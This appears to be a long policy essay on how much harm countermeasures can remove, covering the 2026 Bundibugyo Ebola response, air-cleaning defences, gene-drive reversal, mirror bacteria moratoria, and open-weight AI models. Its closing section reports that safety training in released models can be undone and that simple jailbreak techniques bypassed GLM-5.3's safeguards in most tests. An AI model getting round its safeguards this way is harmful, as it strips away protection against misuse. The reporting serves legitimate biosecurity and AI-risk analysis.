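Reports give two dates for the start of the first vaccine trial. Oxford University launched it on 13 July (day 57). At that point, according to Rogers, in *CEPI-backed Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial launched by Oxford Vaccine Group*, Oxford was recruiting 50 healthy adults but could not vaccinate anyone until regulators had finished a review. The Oxford Vaccine Group vaccinated the first volunteer on 24 July (day 68), which is the starting date in UN News' *New Ebola vaccine trial launches as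 outbreak spreads in DR Congo* (2026). Both dates are correct, but the second is a better measure of progress because the trial could produce no results before the first injection. (UN News also says that the trial used ferrets and monkeys, but Oxford's volunteers were people.)

By 1 August the outbreak had caused 3,748 cases and 1,657 deaths. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) describes what was available on day 100, 25 August:

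- WHO had listed three diagnostic tests for emergency use. An evaluation of six others, designed for use close to the patient, had only recently received ethical approval.
- There was no proven treatment. A trial of an antibody, MBP134, and an antiviral drug, remdesivir, had enrolled more than 200 patients.
- There was no proven vaccine. Two candidates designed for this virus, from Oxford and Moderna, were in Phase 1 trials, which test safety and immune response in a small number of people.
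- An international stockpile had released 70,000 doses of Ervebo, 20,000 for a trial and 50,000 for front-line workers. The manufacturer had no data on whether it worked against Bundibugyo virus.

The mission therefore missed its vaccine and treatment targets. In Kelland's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, CEPI's deputy head, Aurélia Nguyen, said she had thought a vaccine by day 100 unlikely because too little preparation had been done. She also cited the more than 100 armed groups in the region and the time that trials need.

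### Doses without an answer

Manufacturing did not delay the Oxford vaccine. Once the Serum Institute of India had the essential materials, it produced about 620,000 doses in two weeks, and it had them in stock by the time Oxford launched the trial in July.

The efficacy trial, Tumaini, vaccinated its first participant on 26 October (day 162), according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). It began with Ervebo. The Oxford vaccine was added on 30 November (day 197), according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was 129 days after its first injection in a volunteer. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 133 days to get from its first volunteer to its efficacy trial.

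Between 1 August and 30 November, the DRC recorded more than 8,000 further cases while most of those doses sat in storage. Using them immediately would have been risky, because nobody knows whether the vaccine works, and a failed vaccine could have made people less careful and less willing to accept a better one. Tumaini is a compromise. It vaccinates the contacts of confirmed patients, which puts doses where they are most likely to help and lets researchers measure the effect.

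The trial could probably have started sooner. When an outbreak of Sudan virus, another relative, was announced in Uganda in January 2025, researchers began a similar trial four days later because they already had candidate doses and a protocol. That outbreak was too small to show whether the vaccine worked. In 2026, CEPI found that laboratories had useful tests and samples from Ebola survivors but lost time arranging transport and cross-border agreements, which governments can arrange before an outbreak.

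On 2 December (day 199), there was still no proven vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in the DRC, with active transmission in 44 health zones. Channel Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment, prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026) reported that the drug trials might have results before Christmas, while vaccine results were due in 2027.

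About 21% of participants in the treatment trial had died early in their follow-up, compared with about half of patients in the wider outbreak. This difference doesn't show that the drugs work, because the trial figure combines all participants, and patients who reach a trial centre may be less ill or get better general care than those who don't. Testing whether the drugs work requires comparing patients who received them with similar patients who did not.

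### Slowing an outbreak without a vaccine

Uganda, which also had cases of the disease and no proven vaccine, declared its outbreak over on 28 July, after 20 cases and two deaths, according to Langtree (2026), in *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates*. Health workers can stop Ebola by finding patients, isolating them and monitoring their contacts, if they can reach nearly all of them. In the DRC, they were following up 79% to 84% of contacts, below the 95% target, amid fighting, displacement and fear.

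Even there, recorded cases did not keep doubling at a constant rate. WHO had counted 5,794 cases by 26 August. Based on its totals, earlier in August there were about 570 new cases a week, and from 26 August to 2 December there were about 480 a week. Some cases probably went unrecorded, so the true trend could be worse. But anyone who assumed that cases would keep doubling at the summer rate would have predicted a much larger outbreak and given a late vaccine too much credit for preventing it.

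### When nobody recognises the agent

HIV is the closest modern example of an unfamiliar agent. US doctors reported the first cluster of unexplained illness in June 1981. Scientists isolated the virus in 1983, a blood test reached the market in 1985, and the first drug followed in 1987. Highly effective drug combinations did not arrive until 1996, and there is still no vaccine.

Part of the delay came from weaker technology and political neglect. Modern laboratories could sequence such a virus in days, but they would still need to find out how it causes disease and which immune response, if any, protects people. HIV hides its genetic material inside human cells and mutates quickly, so knowing its sequence did not lead to a vaccine as it did for COVID-19.

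An unfamiliar agent might not be a virus, and platforms built for viral proteins could then be of little use. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, are an extreme example. Nobody can responsibly promise a countermeasure against such threats by a particular date.

### Which steps can AI shorten?

AI is most useful for design. Models can predict the structure of a viral protein, propose antibodies and search existing drugs for ones that might work. In its January assessment, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat describes AI as cutting development from years to months. That could be true for a new drug or an unfamiliar agent, where design can take years. Designing a vaccine on an existing platform may take only days, so faster design would save little time.

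AI may help more before an outbreak, when researchers have time to use the results. They could design and test candidate countermeasures for whole virus families, including rare members such as Bundibugyo virus. CEPI is building an AI platform to find promising vaccine candidates from data on viruses, trials and regulation.

AI can help detect outbreaks by finding unusual patterns in hospital records or genetic sequences. MIT's VaxSeer predicts which flu strains a vaccine should target. For one of the two flu subtypes it studied, MIT reported that VaxSeer's choices did better than the WHO's in nine of ten past seasons. Flu is a favourable case because laboratories around the world have collected samples for decades, and a model can't flag an outbreak where nobody takes samples.

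AI can shorten the preparation for a trial by drafting protocols, choosing sites and checking data, but it can do much less to shorten the trial itself. Each patient in the Bundibugyo treatment trial has a 28-day follow-up, and a vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants encounter the virus. A model that could reliably use early immune responses to predict whether a vaccine protects people would help a great deal, but researchers would need results from earlier trials to confirm its predictions.

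Manufacturers can use AI to improve yields and spot faulty batches, but cells still take time to grow and factories take time to build. AI can also plan delivery routes and forecast demand, but it can't make a road safe or persuade a frightened family to let a vaccination team in.

To estimate roughly how much these limits matter, suppose AI had halved the 198 days between the COVID-19 sequence and the large trials, but left the last 128 days unchanged. The first authorisation would have come on day 227, three months earlier than it did. The vaccine would still have missed the 100-day target by four months, but if cases had been doubling every 21 days with no other controls, there would have been about 26 times fewer cases at authorisation.

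AI also has offensive uses. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance on engineering pathogens. It calls for investment in AI for surveillance and countermeasures, and in safeguards on the models. The January assessment cites a finding that almost one in four advanced biological AI tools raises immediate concerns about misuse. Better design tools may therefore increase the number of threats as well as shorten the time needed to respond to each one.

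### Protection that works before anyone names the disease

Some defences don't depend on knowing the agent. A respirator filters particles whether they carry flu or something new, and people can buy it years in advance. This removes the design step and most of the delay, at least for diseases that spread through the air. (These measures would do much less against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids.)

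Even weak protection can have a large effect on a growing epidemic. Suppose each patient infects two others a week later. Over 100 days, weekly new cases grow about 20,000-fold. Protective measures that prevent half of infections would stop this growth. If they prevent only a third, each patient infects 1.33 others, and weekly cases grow about 61-fold over the same period. Cases would then take about 241 days to grow 20,000-fold, which leaves about 140 more days to develop a vaccine.

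#### Respirators

US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator cuts the wearer's exposure to a tenth. Disposable N95 masks cost around a dollar each. A reusable rubber respirator costs perhaps $30, so giving one to each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, plus storage and replacement filters. For comparison, CEPI estimates that COVID-19 caused $13.8 trillion in lost output.

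Evidence that respirators work in actual use is weaker than the evidence from filtration tests. Loeb and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers to wear N95s or medical masks when caring for COVID-19 patients. About 9.3% of the N95 group and 10.5% of the medical-mask group caught the disease, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and workers could also catch the virus at home. People also have to wear a respirator properly at the right moments, which is hard to keep up for months.

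#### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation and filters require less effort from the people they protect. In a room with two air changes an hour, a filter that adds the equivalent of four more would cut the amount of virus in the air by about two thirds, if the air mixes well. It would do less for two people talking face to face.

A portable filter for a classroom might cost $200, or $8 for each of 25 pupils, not counting electricity and replacement filters. Installing ventilation in an old building costs far more. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region found that mechanical ventilation was associated with at least a 74% lower risk of COVID-19 infection. But only 316 of the classrooms had it, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

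#### Ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light can disable airborne microbes. The older method shines it across the upper part of a room, away from people's eyes and skin. Escombe and colleagues (2009) tested this in a hospital in Lima by piping air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals breathing untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5% when the lamps were on. That is a reduction of almost three quarters, but it may be smaller for people, who also breathe air outside the ward.

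Far-ultraviolet light barely penetrates living skin because of its short wavelength, so lamps can shine it directly into an occupied room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that five lamps cut the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4% while staying within a US guideline for skin exposure. The effect was equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation, and there is less evidence on exposure over many years.

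Chamber tests of germicidal ultraviolet lamps don't measure how many infections the lamps would prevent across a city. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested units in the shared areas of Australian care homes. In the main comparison, the units were associated with about 9% fewer respiratory infections, but the difference was not statistically significant. A further analysis over time suggested a reduction of about 12%. Residents could still infect one another in places without the units. Each fixture can cost hundreds of dollars or more, so it would make sense to start with crowded rooms and measure illness there before installing them everywhere.

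#### Broad monitoring

Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers, and look for anything new or growing quickly. Most of this material comes from harmless microbes, so finding a rare virus takes a lot of sequencing. Detecting a virus at one tenth of the prevalence takes roughly ten times as much sequencing, but it would give 23 days' extra warning if cases double every week, and 70 days' if they double every three weeks.

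A US programme that tests volunteers arriving at airports reported one Omicron subvariant 43 days before anyone else in the country, and a second 7 days before. This is encouraging, but the programme was searching for a known virus. An unfamiliar sequence would be harder to interpret, and officials might hesitate to close an airport over a few genetic fragments found in sewage.

### Does biology favour the attacker?

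In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that attackers have a basic advantage in biology. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they do this extremely fast, much of the damage happens before they can respond. Amodei supports investment in vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner air, but thinks that until these defences improve a great deal, preventing misuse has to be the main defence.

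The Bundibugyo outbreak gives this argument considerable support. Developers knew the virus family, had working platforms and produced hundreds of thousands of doses, yet more than 6,000 people died before anyone could show that a vaccine worked. An attacker could also choose an agent for which there is no countermeasure. If the released capability is a method rather than a single agent, a vaccine against the first agent made with it may not work against the next one.

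One reply is that attackers face slow steps too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempted biological attacks failed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such programmes depend on practical skills that people can't easily learn from documents. Attackers also can't run a proper trial to learn how an altered agent would spread among people. These obstacles make attacks less likely but do little to reduce the harm from one that succeeds. AI may also supply some of the missing guidance, so past failures are less reassuring than they were ten years ago.

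Public health measures can also contain an outbreak without a proven vaccine. Uganda contained Bundibugyo this way, and many countries together contained SARS in 2003 after about 8,000 cases. People with these diseases mostly become infectious after they develop symptoms, so health workers can find them in time. These measures are much less effective when people spread a disease before they feel ill, as happened with COVID-19.

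The biologist Kevin Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) probably gives the best reply. Esvelt largely accepts that vaccines could arrive too late, so he wants society to rely on early detection, good respirators for essential workers and germicidal light in buildings. Amodei's asymmetry comes from having to respond after the attack. Equipment already in place avoids much of that problem and could also protect against several agents at once.

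So far this argument is mostly about what governments could build. Few workplaces have reusable respirators for everyone, and far-ultraviolet lamps are still rare. For now, r depends on the equipment people already have. It might be high for a non-contagious agent with a stockpiled drug, but for a fast, airborne agent that spreads before symptoms and has no existing vaccine, it could be close to zero in the first months, when the epidemic is growing fastest.

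## Calling back self-spreading organisms

Somebody has to deliver a patch to each computer or a vaccine to each person. If a dangerous organism spreads through the wild by itself, people may never deliver a countermeasure widely enough to catch up with it. In that case r, the share of harm removed, could depend on whether the countermeasure also spreads by itself. Researchers have designed ways to reverse a gene drive, a genetic element that more offspring inherit than chance would predict, and some of these work in cage experiments. There is currently no prospect of a comparable countermeasure for mirror bacteria, which are still hypothetical.

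Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who favours respirators and germicidal light as defences against pandemics, pioneered a new kind of gene drive in 2013 and in 2019 began receiving funding for biosecurity research that included mirror life, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

### How a gene drive spreads

An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene variant passes it to about half of its young. With a gene drive, the proportion can be close to all of them. Most current designs use the gene-editing tool CRISPR and work like this:

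1. The drive contains the gene for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a guide that directs Cas9 to one place in the genome.
2. A mosquito inherits the drive from one parent and ordinary DNA from the other.
3. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the ordinary chromosome.
4. The cell repairs the cut by copying the other chromosome, which contains the drive. Both chromosomes now have it, so nearly all the young will too.

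Let q be the drive's share of the gene copies in a population, and c the fraction of cases in which step 4 succeeds. If the insects mate at random and the drive does them no harm, its share in the next generation is q + c × q × (1 − q). With c = 0.9, a drive that starts at 1% reaches 22% after five generations and 99% after ten. An ordinary variant would stay at about 1%.

Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria, either by making mosquitoes resistant to the parasite or by reducing their numbers. Since a small release could change a whole population, many researchers also want a way to reverse the change.

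### Overwriting or disabling the drive

Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014) proposed a "reversal drive" in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* to overwrite a gene drive that has already been released. The reversal drive carries a guide RNA that matches the first drive's DNA. When an insect inherits both, the reversal drive cuts the first drive and copies itself into its place. The researchers also proposed an immunising drive, which changes the target sequence in wild insects so that the unwanted drive cannot cut it.

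Later designs leave out Cas9. *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives* describes these as braking systems. A brake carries only guides and uses the Cas9 that the unwanted drive produces, so it can copy itself only in insects that also have the drive. This makes it safer, because it can't sweep through a population the drive never reached, but it also spreads more slowly as the drive becomes rare.

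The formula above can also include a brake. Suppose officials notice the drive after five generations, when it makes up 22% of gene copies, and release enough insects carrying the brake for it to make up 1%. Assume the brake overwrites the drive in 90% of cases, leaves ordinary DNA alone and doesn't harm the insects. The drive keeps spreading for another five generations and peaks at about 91%. It falls below 1% twelve generations after the brake's release. By then, fewer than one gene copy in 10,000 is the original, unmodified version.

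If officials instead release enough insects for the brake to make up 20% of gene copies, the drive peaks at about 34% and falls below 1% after nine generations, with about 9% of gene copies still the original. A larger release therefore prevents more of the harm, but it requires breeding more insects in time.

### Removal or coexistence?

The example leaves out any harm that a drive or a brake may do to the insects' survival or reproduction. *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives* (Vella, Gunning and colleagues, 2017) includes this harm in its models of several countermeasures. The result depends on the type of countermeasure, how much it harms the insects, and the size and timing of the release. Some combinations of these factors remove the drive. In others, the drive, the countermeasure and the original gene persist together, sometimes in cycles.

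The cycles resemble those of predators and prey. While the drive is common, the brake has many copies to overwrite. Once the drive is rare, the brake loses its advantage, and if it harms the insects even slightly, insects with the original gene out-reproduce those with the brake. The few remaining drives can then spread again by converting the original gene. Eliminating the drive permanently is easier if it has nothing left to convert, but that means losing the original gene too.

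A simpler option is to release resistant insects, which carry an altered target that the drive can't cut. *Can a Population Targeted by a CRISPR-Based Homing Gene Drive Be Rescued?* points out that this doesn't bring back the original population either, because if it works, every insect carries the altered target. Resistance also works poorly against a drive that barely harms its carriers, because resistant insects then have little advantage over the others.

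A brake on a drive intended to wipe out a population also has to work before the population collapses. The same 2020 paper finds that a brake is not guaranteed to prevent eradication, and that it does better if it also restores the insects' health or fertility. In the first example above, a brake that would eventually overcome the drive might do so too late.

### Flies and mosquitoes in cages

Xu and colleagues built two kinds of genetic element in fruit flies to stop gene drives (*Active Genetic Neutralizing Elements for Halting or Deleting Gene Drives*, 2020).

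The halting element, called an e-CHACR, sits elsewhere in the genome. One of its guides lets it copy itself, and another directs Cas9 to cut the gene for Cas9, which breaks the drive. According to *Gene drives*, a review of malaria applications, e-CHACRs disabled Cas9 with more than 99% efficiency within ten generations. Both the broken drive and the e-CHACR stay in the genome.

The deleting element, an ERACR, uses guide RNAs to cut on both sides of the drive and then replaces it. The ERACR spread most reliably when it also carried a working version of the gene the drive had disrupted. ERACRs come closer to a true reversal, but they can occasionally recombine with the drive because the two share short stretches of DNA.

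*A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread* describes another method, tested in a 2021 experiment with *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that is a major carrier of malaria. The researchers gave the mosquitoes a gene for a protein that blocks Cas9. A single release of males with this gene stopped a highly effective drive and kept the caged population from collapsing. D'Amato and colleagues (2024) found that the method also worked in larger cages, where the mosquitoes had a more natural mix of ages and behaviour.

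These are good results, but a brake is more likely to work in a cage, where the insects can't fly away and the researchers know exactly which drive they are trying to stop. In the wild, the drive could spread across a border or to an island that the brake never reaches. Nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the wild by the end of 2025, so the evidence on reversal outside the laboratory comes from models.

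Developers can also limit a drive before releasing it. *Reflection on the Challenges, Accomplishments, and New Frontiers of Gene Drives* describes "split" drives, whose parts sit at separate places in the genome so that offspring don't reliably inherit the complete set. Habtewold and colleagues (2025) used a split design in Tanzania to engineer mosquitoes that suppressed malaria parasites taken from infected children. The modification spread through inheritance only when the researchers supplied Cas9 separately. A drive that stops by itself reduces the need for recall, but it also does less good per insect released.

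### What stays changed

Even a successful reversal leaves foreign DNA in the population, in the form of a broken drive, the brake or an altered target. This DNA may be harmless, but the population still differs genetically from the original.

A gene drive's ecological effects may outlast its genetic ones. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, a 2020 assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, notes that reversal drives might not restore the wild type or fully undo the first drive's ecological effects. If a mosquito species disappears from a valley for three years and a rival species moves in, correcting the mosquito's genes won't remove the rival. Esvelt and colleagues made the same point in 2014. In the terms used earlier, a reversal drive provides mostly prevention and only a little repair.

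### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms. Like a left and a right glove, the two forms have the same parts but can't replace each other. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every chiral molecule.

No mirror organism exists. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that one could be created in ten to 30 years. Chemists can already make mirror versions of genes and some proteins, but nobody has made a mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, or assembled a living cell from scratch, whether mirror or normal. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror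 organism, although funders in the US, the EU and China have supported work in that direction, some of it as recently as 2019.

The modern debate began in December 2024, when Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists published a warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, in *Science*. Several of them had previously hoped to create mirror cells. The group concludes that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" but could not rule out such infections.

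Mirror bacteria could evade the immune system because of the shape of their molecules. Immune cells recognise bacteria by molecules that fit their receptors, and the mirror versions mostly wouldn't fit. The body also has to cut up a bacterium's proteins before it can make most kinds of antibody, and its enzymes struggle to cut mirror proteins. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, describes the evidence in a 300-page technical report that accompanied a warning about mirror bacteria. Mice made antibodies to natural proteins but no detectable antibodies to the mirror versions. People with a rare disorder that disables a similar step in immunity get constant infections and seldom live past the age of ten, even with preventive antibiotics.

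This evidence is indirect, because it comes from isolated proteins rather than whole bacteria, and from people with inherited disorders, who are fighting microbes that have evolved to infect people. But it gives a specific reason to expect weak immunity in many species.

Outside the body, bacteria die mainly because viruses called phages infect them or other microbes eat them. Phages could not reproduce in a mirror cell, and many of the microbes might not recognise or digest one. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread even if it grew slowly.

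### Why countermeasures might not be enough

In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO expects a few existing antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria in people, because their action doesn't depend on molecular handedness, and thinks researchers could develop new drugs and vaccines. These would face the usual delays in testing, manufacture and delivery, and the bacteria might become resistant. WHO thinks it would probably be impossible to deploy countermeasures for the environment and all the other species at risk.

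Suppose, for illustration, that half the expected harm comes from human infections and half from damage to crops and wild species. A treatment that prevents 90% of the harm from infections and none of the other damage has an r of 0.45. The true figure could be lower, because people protected from infection could still go hungry if crops fail.

The obvious way to reach the rest of the environment is to release something that spreads, as with a gene drive. Scientists could in principle make mirror phages, which would multiply wherever there were mirror bacteria. In a passage that Hanks quotes in The Debrief, the technical report concluded that phages could reduce the bacteria's peak numbers but had "little realistic prospect" of averting the large, irreversible harms. According to a reader's comment on *Mirror phages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, phages might substantially reduce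 the amount of mirror bacteria but couldn't eliminate them, sterilise a contaminated area or stop the bacteria from getting established.

A brake and a phage both need their target to spread, so both slow down when the target is rare. The targets that survive are much more dangerous if they are bacteria. A gene drive spreads only when insects that carry it mate with insects that lack it, so it cannot spread further once the brake has replaced the original gene. Mirror bacteria need only food to multiply, so if phages killed 99.9% of a population and the survivors then grew by 10% a day, their numbers would recover in about 73 days.

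The drive is also confined to one species, or to a few that interbreed, and spreads one generation at a time. Its brake spreads through the same matings, so it can follow the drive wherever carriers of the two interbreed. Mirror bacteria could live in soil, water and many unrelated hosts, and would evolve differently in each, so a phage that worked in one place might fail in another.

Researchers can test a brake against a real gene drive in a cage. But a full test of a mirror phage would require the mirror bacteria it was meant to guard against, because phages reproduce only inside their hosts.

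Built-in safeguards have a similar problem. A laboratory could make mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues warn that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that once one laboratory has shown how to make the bacteria, another could repeat the work without it.

### Would mirror bacteria survive in the wild?

The strongest scientific challenge to the warning is that mirror cells may not find enough food, because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a May 2026 preprint, models competition between mirror and natural organisms and concludes that mirror life is "highly unlikely" to become widespread because it would have too little to eat and too many competitors.

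Six scientists, five of whom had signed the 2024 warning, argued in a July reply that the preprint's own models support a different conclusion (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026, *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*). Mirror bacteria fail in the models where every cell has the same risk of death, but they can often invade when the models include predators or other causes of death that affect only natural bacteria.

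For example, suppose the natural bacteria in a pond add 100% to their numbers each day and lose the same amount, 70 points to phages and predators and 30 to other causes. Mirror bacteria are short of food and add only 50%, but they lose only the 30% due to other causes, so they grow by 20% a day. If phages and predators instead account for 30 points and other causes for 70, the mirror bacteria lose more than they add and die out.

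The dispute is therefore largely about what kills bacteria in real soil, water and animals. Agashe and colleagues say that phages, predators and immune systems often dominate in the places richest in life, whereas the preprint treats strong control by predators as a special case. Their reply seems more convincing on this point, because it accepts the preprint's mathematics and disputes only how common one of its conditions is. Showing that invasion is plausible in many places also falls well short of showing that a global catastrophe is likely.

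Other scientists doubt that anyone can say much yet. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, says we don't know whether mirror organisms would be viable or stable outside very controlled conditions. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), the record of a September 2025 US workshop, describes a wide range of views and a shortage of evidence. One participant thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating organism. But Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the warning and supported its main findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025).

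How sure we need to be that mirror bacteria are safe before creating them depends on what we would give up by not creating them. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. If a catastrophe would do 100,000 times as much harm as the organism would do good, creating it is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000. A judgment that catastrophe is "highly unlikely" is far too imprecise to show that the chance is that low.

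### Prevention before the first organism

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) concludes that prevention has to come before anyone creates the first mirror organism, because containment and defence could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The report finds little value in adjusting policy as the technology develops, since there are few reliable warning signs.

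The report advises the US to treat countermeasures and resilience as "constrained contingencies", meaning a limited fallback. The limits are probably there partly because a country that studied defences in secret might look as if it was preparing a weapon, and a rival might respond by starting its own programme. Kalra and colleagues want the US to work openly with China and to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that somebody else is doing so. Adamala and colleagues also want any research on countermeasures to be open and international. They think countermeasures might offer some local protection if prevention fails.

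### The terms of a moratorium

Several groups have called for a halt, on somewhat different terms.

- Adamala and colleagues would forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. This would hold unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger, and the measures would come up for regular review.
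- A statement signed at the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference opposes creating mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the last two. The first two are pauses in the sense used here, because evidence could end them, but only by showing that the organism is much less dangerous than its critics fear. A good countermeasure would not end them, whereas Bostrom's proposed halt on assemblers would have ended once defences were ready.

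No moratorium was in force when Ireland wrote in February 2026. Several US funders had refused to support work on creating mirror life, while the UK's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that researchers may find another funder unless refusals are widespread. They estimate that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might create mirror bacteria sooner than the ten or more years usually expected.

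Scientists who make mirror molecules worry that a halt would extend to their own work. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, said that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror proteins, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". The 2024 warning proposes no new restrictions on most of this research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* also rates the risks from mirror molecules as low and those from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

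The main disagreement is about work that falls between mirror drugs and mirror cells, especially building a mirror ribosome. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should build one. At a 2026 panel, Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued for clear, narrow limits instead of sweeping global rules (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*). A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, wants research to stop much further short of a mirror cell. The contributor argues that checkpoints researchers can pass after a review are not enough, because each legitimate advance makes the remaining steps easier for somebody who ignores the rules, and accepts that stopping this early may block some useful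 science.

Experiments that don't need a mirror organism could provide some of the missing evidence. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that laboratories should test whether immune systems recognise mirror components. Computer simulations already suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. A strong immune response would considerably weaken the case for a moratorium. Whether a whole mirror bacterium could live in a pond is harder to settle, because the most direct test would require creating one, which the moratorium is meant to prevent.

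## Giving defenders a head start over released AI models

Defenders can often study a dangerous AI capability before most attackers have it, whereas nobody can safely build a mirror bacterium to test a defence against it. The most capable models usually appear first as closed models, which run on the developer's computers and which customers use over the internet. Open-weight models with similar abilities tend to follow some months later. Since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, r (the share of harm removed) depends a great deal on what defenders get done in those months.

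### Why nobody can take back downloaded weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and enough computing power can run it without its developer's help or knowledge.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that these options are "lost permanently" once the weights are published.

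Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but users can often undo that training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can be enough. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with less skilled users. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that licences forbidding misuse are hard to enforce. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it.

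A more durable safeguard, available only before release, is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Further training can't easily teach the model what was left out, although users can still give it the missing information themselves.

Z.ai, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's closed models. (The researchers published the analysis for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.)

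### The same ability gets cheaper

Once an AI model exists, the cost of matching it falls quickly because chips improve, algorithms become more efficient, and knowledge of how to build it spreads. This happens even though the cost of building the world's best model has tended to rise. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within about a year.

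Running a model can also become much cheaper. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on cyber tasks that both always solved. At advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between keeping track of the most advanced models and keeping everyone from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. A government can do the first by watching a few very expensive projects, but the second requires it to watch more people every year.

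Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner's 2025 essay responds to a common argument that governments should keep the most dangerous AI models out of most people's hands indefinitely. Proponents reason that AI could make devastating cyber or biological attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society can't reliably stop them.

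Toner accepts the argument up to its conclusion, but thinks indefinite control would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. Many supporters of open models stop at that objection, but Toner does not, because showing that controls would fail does not reduce the danger.

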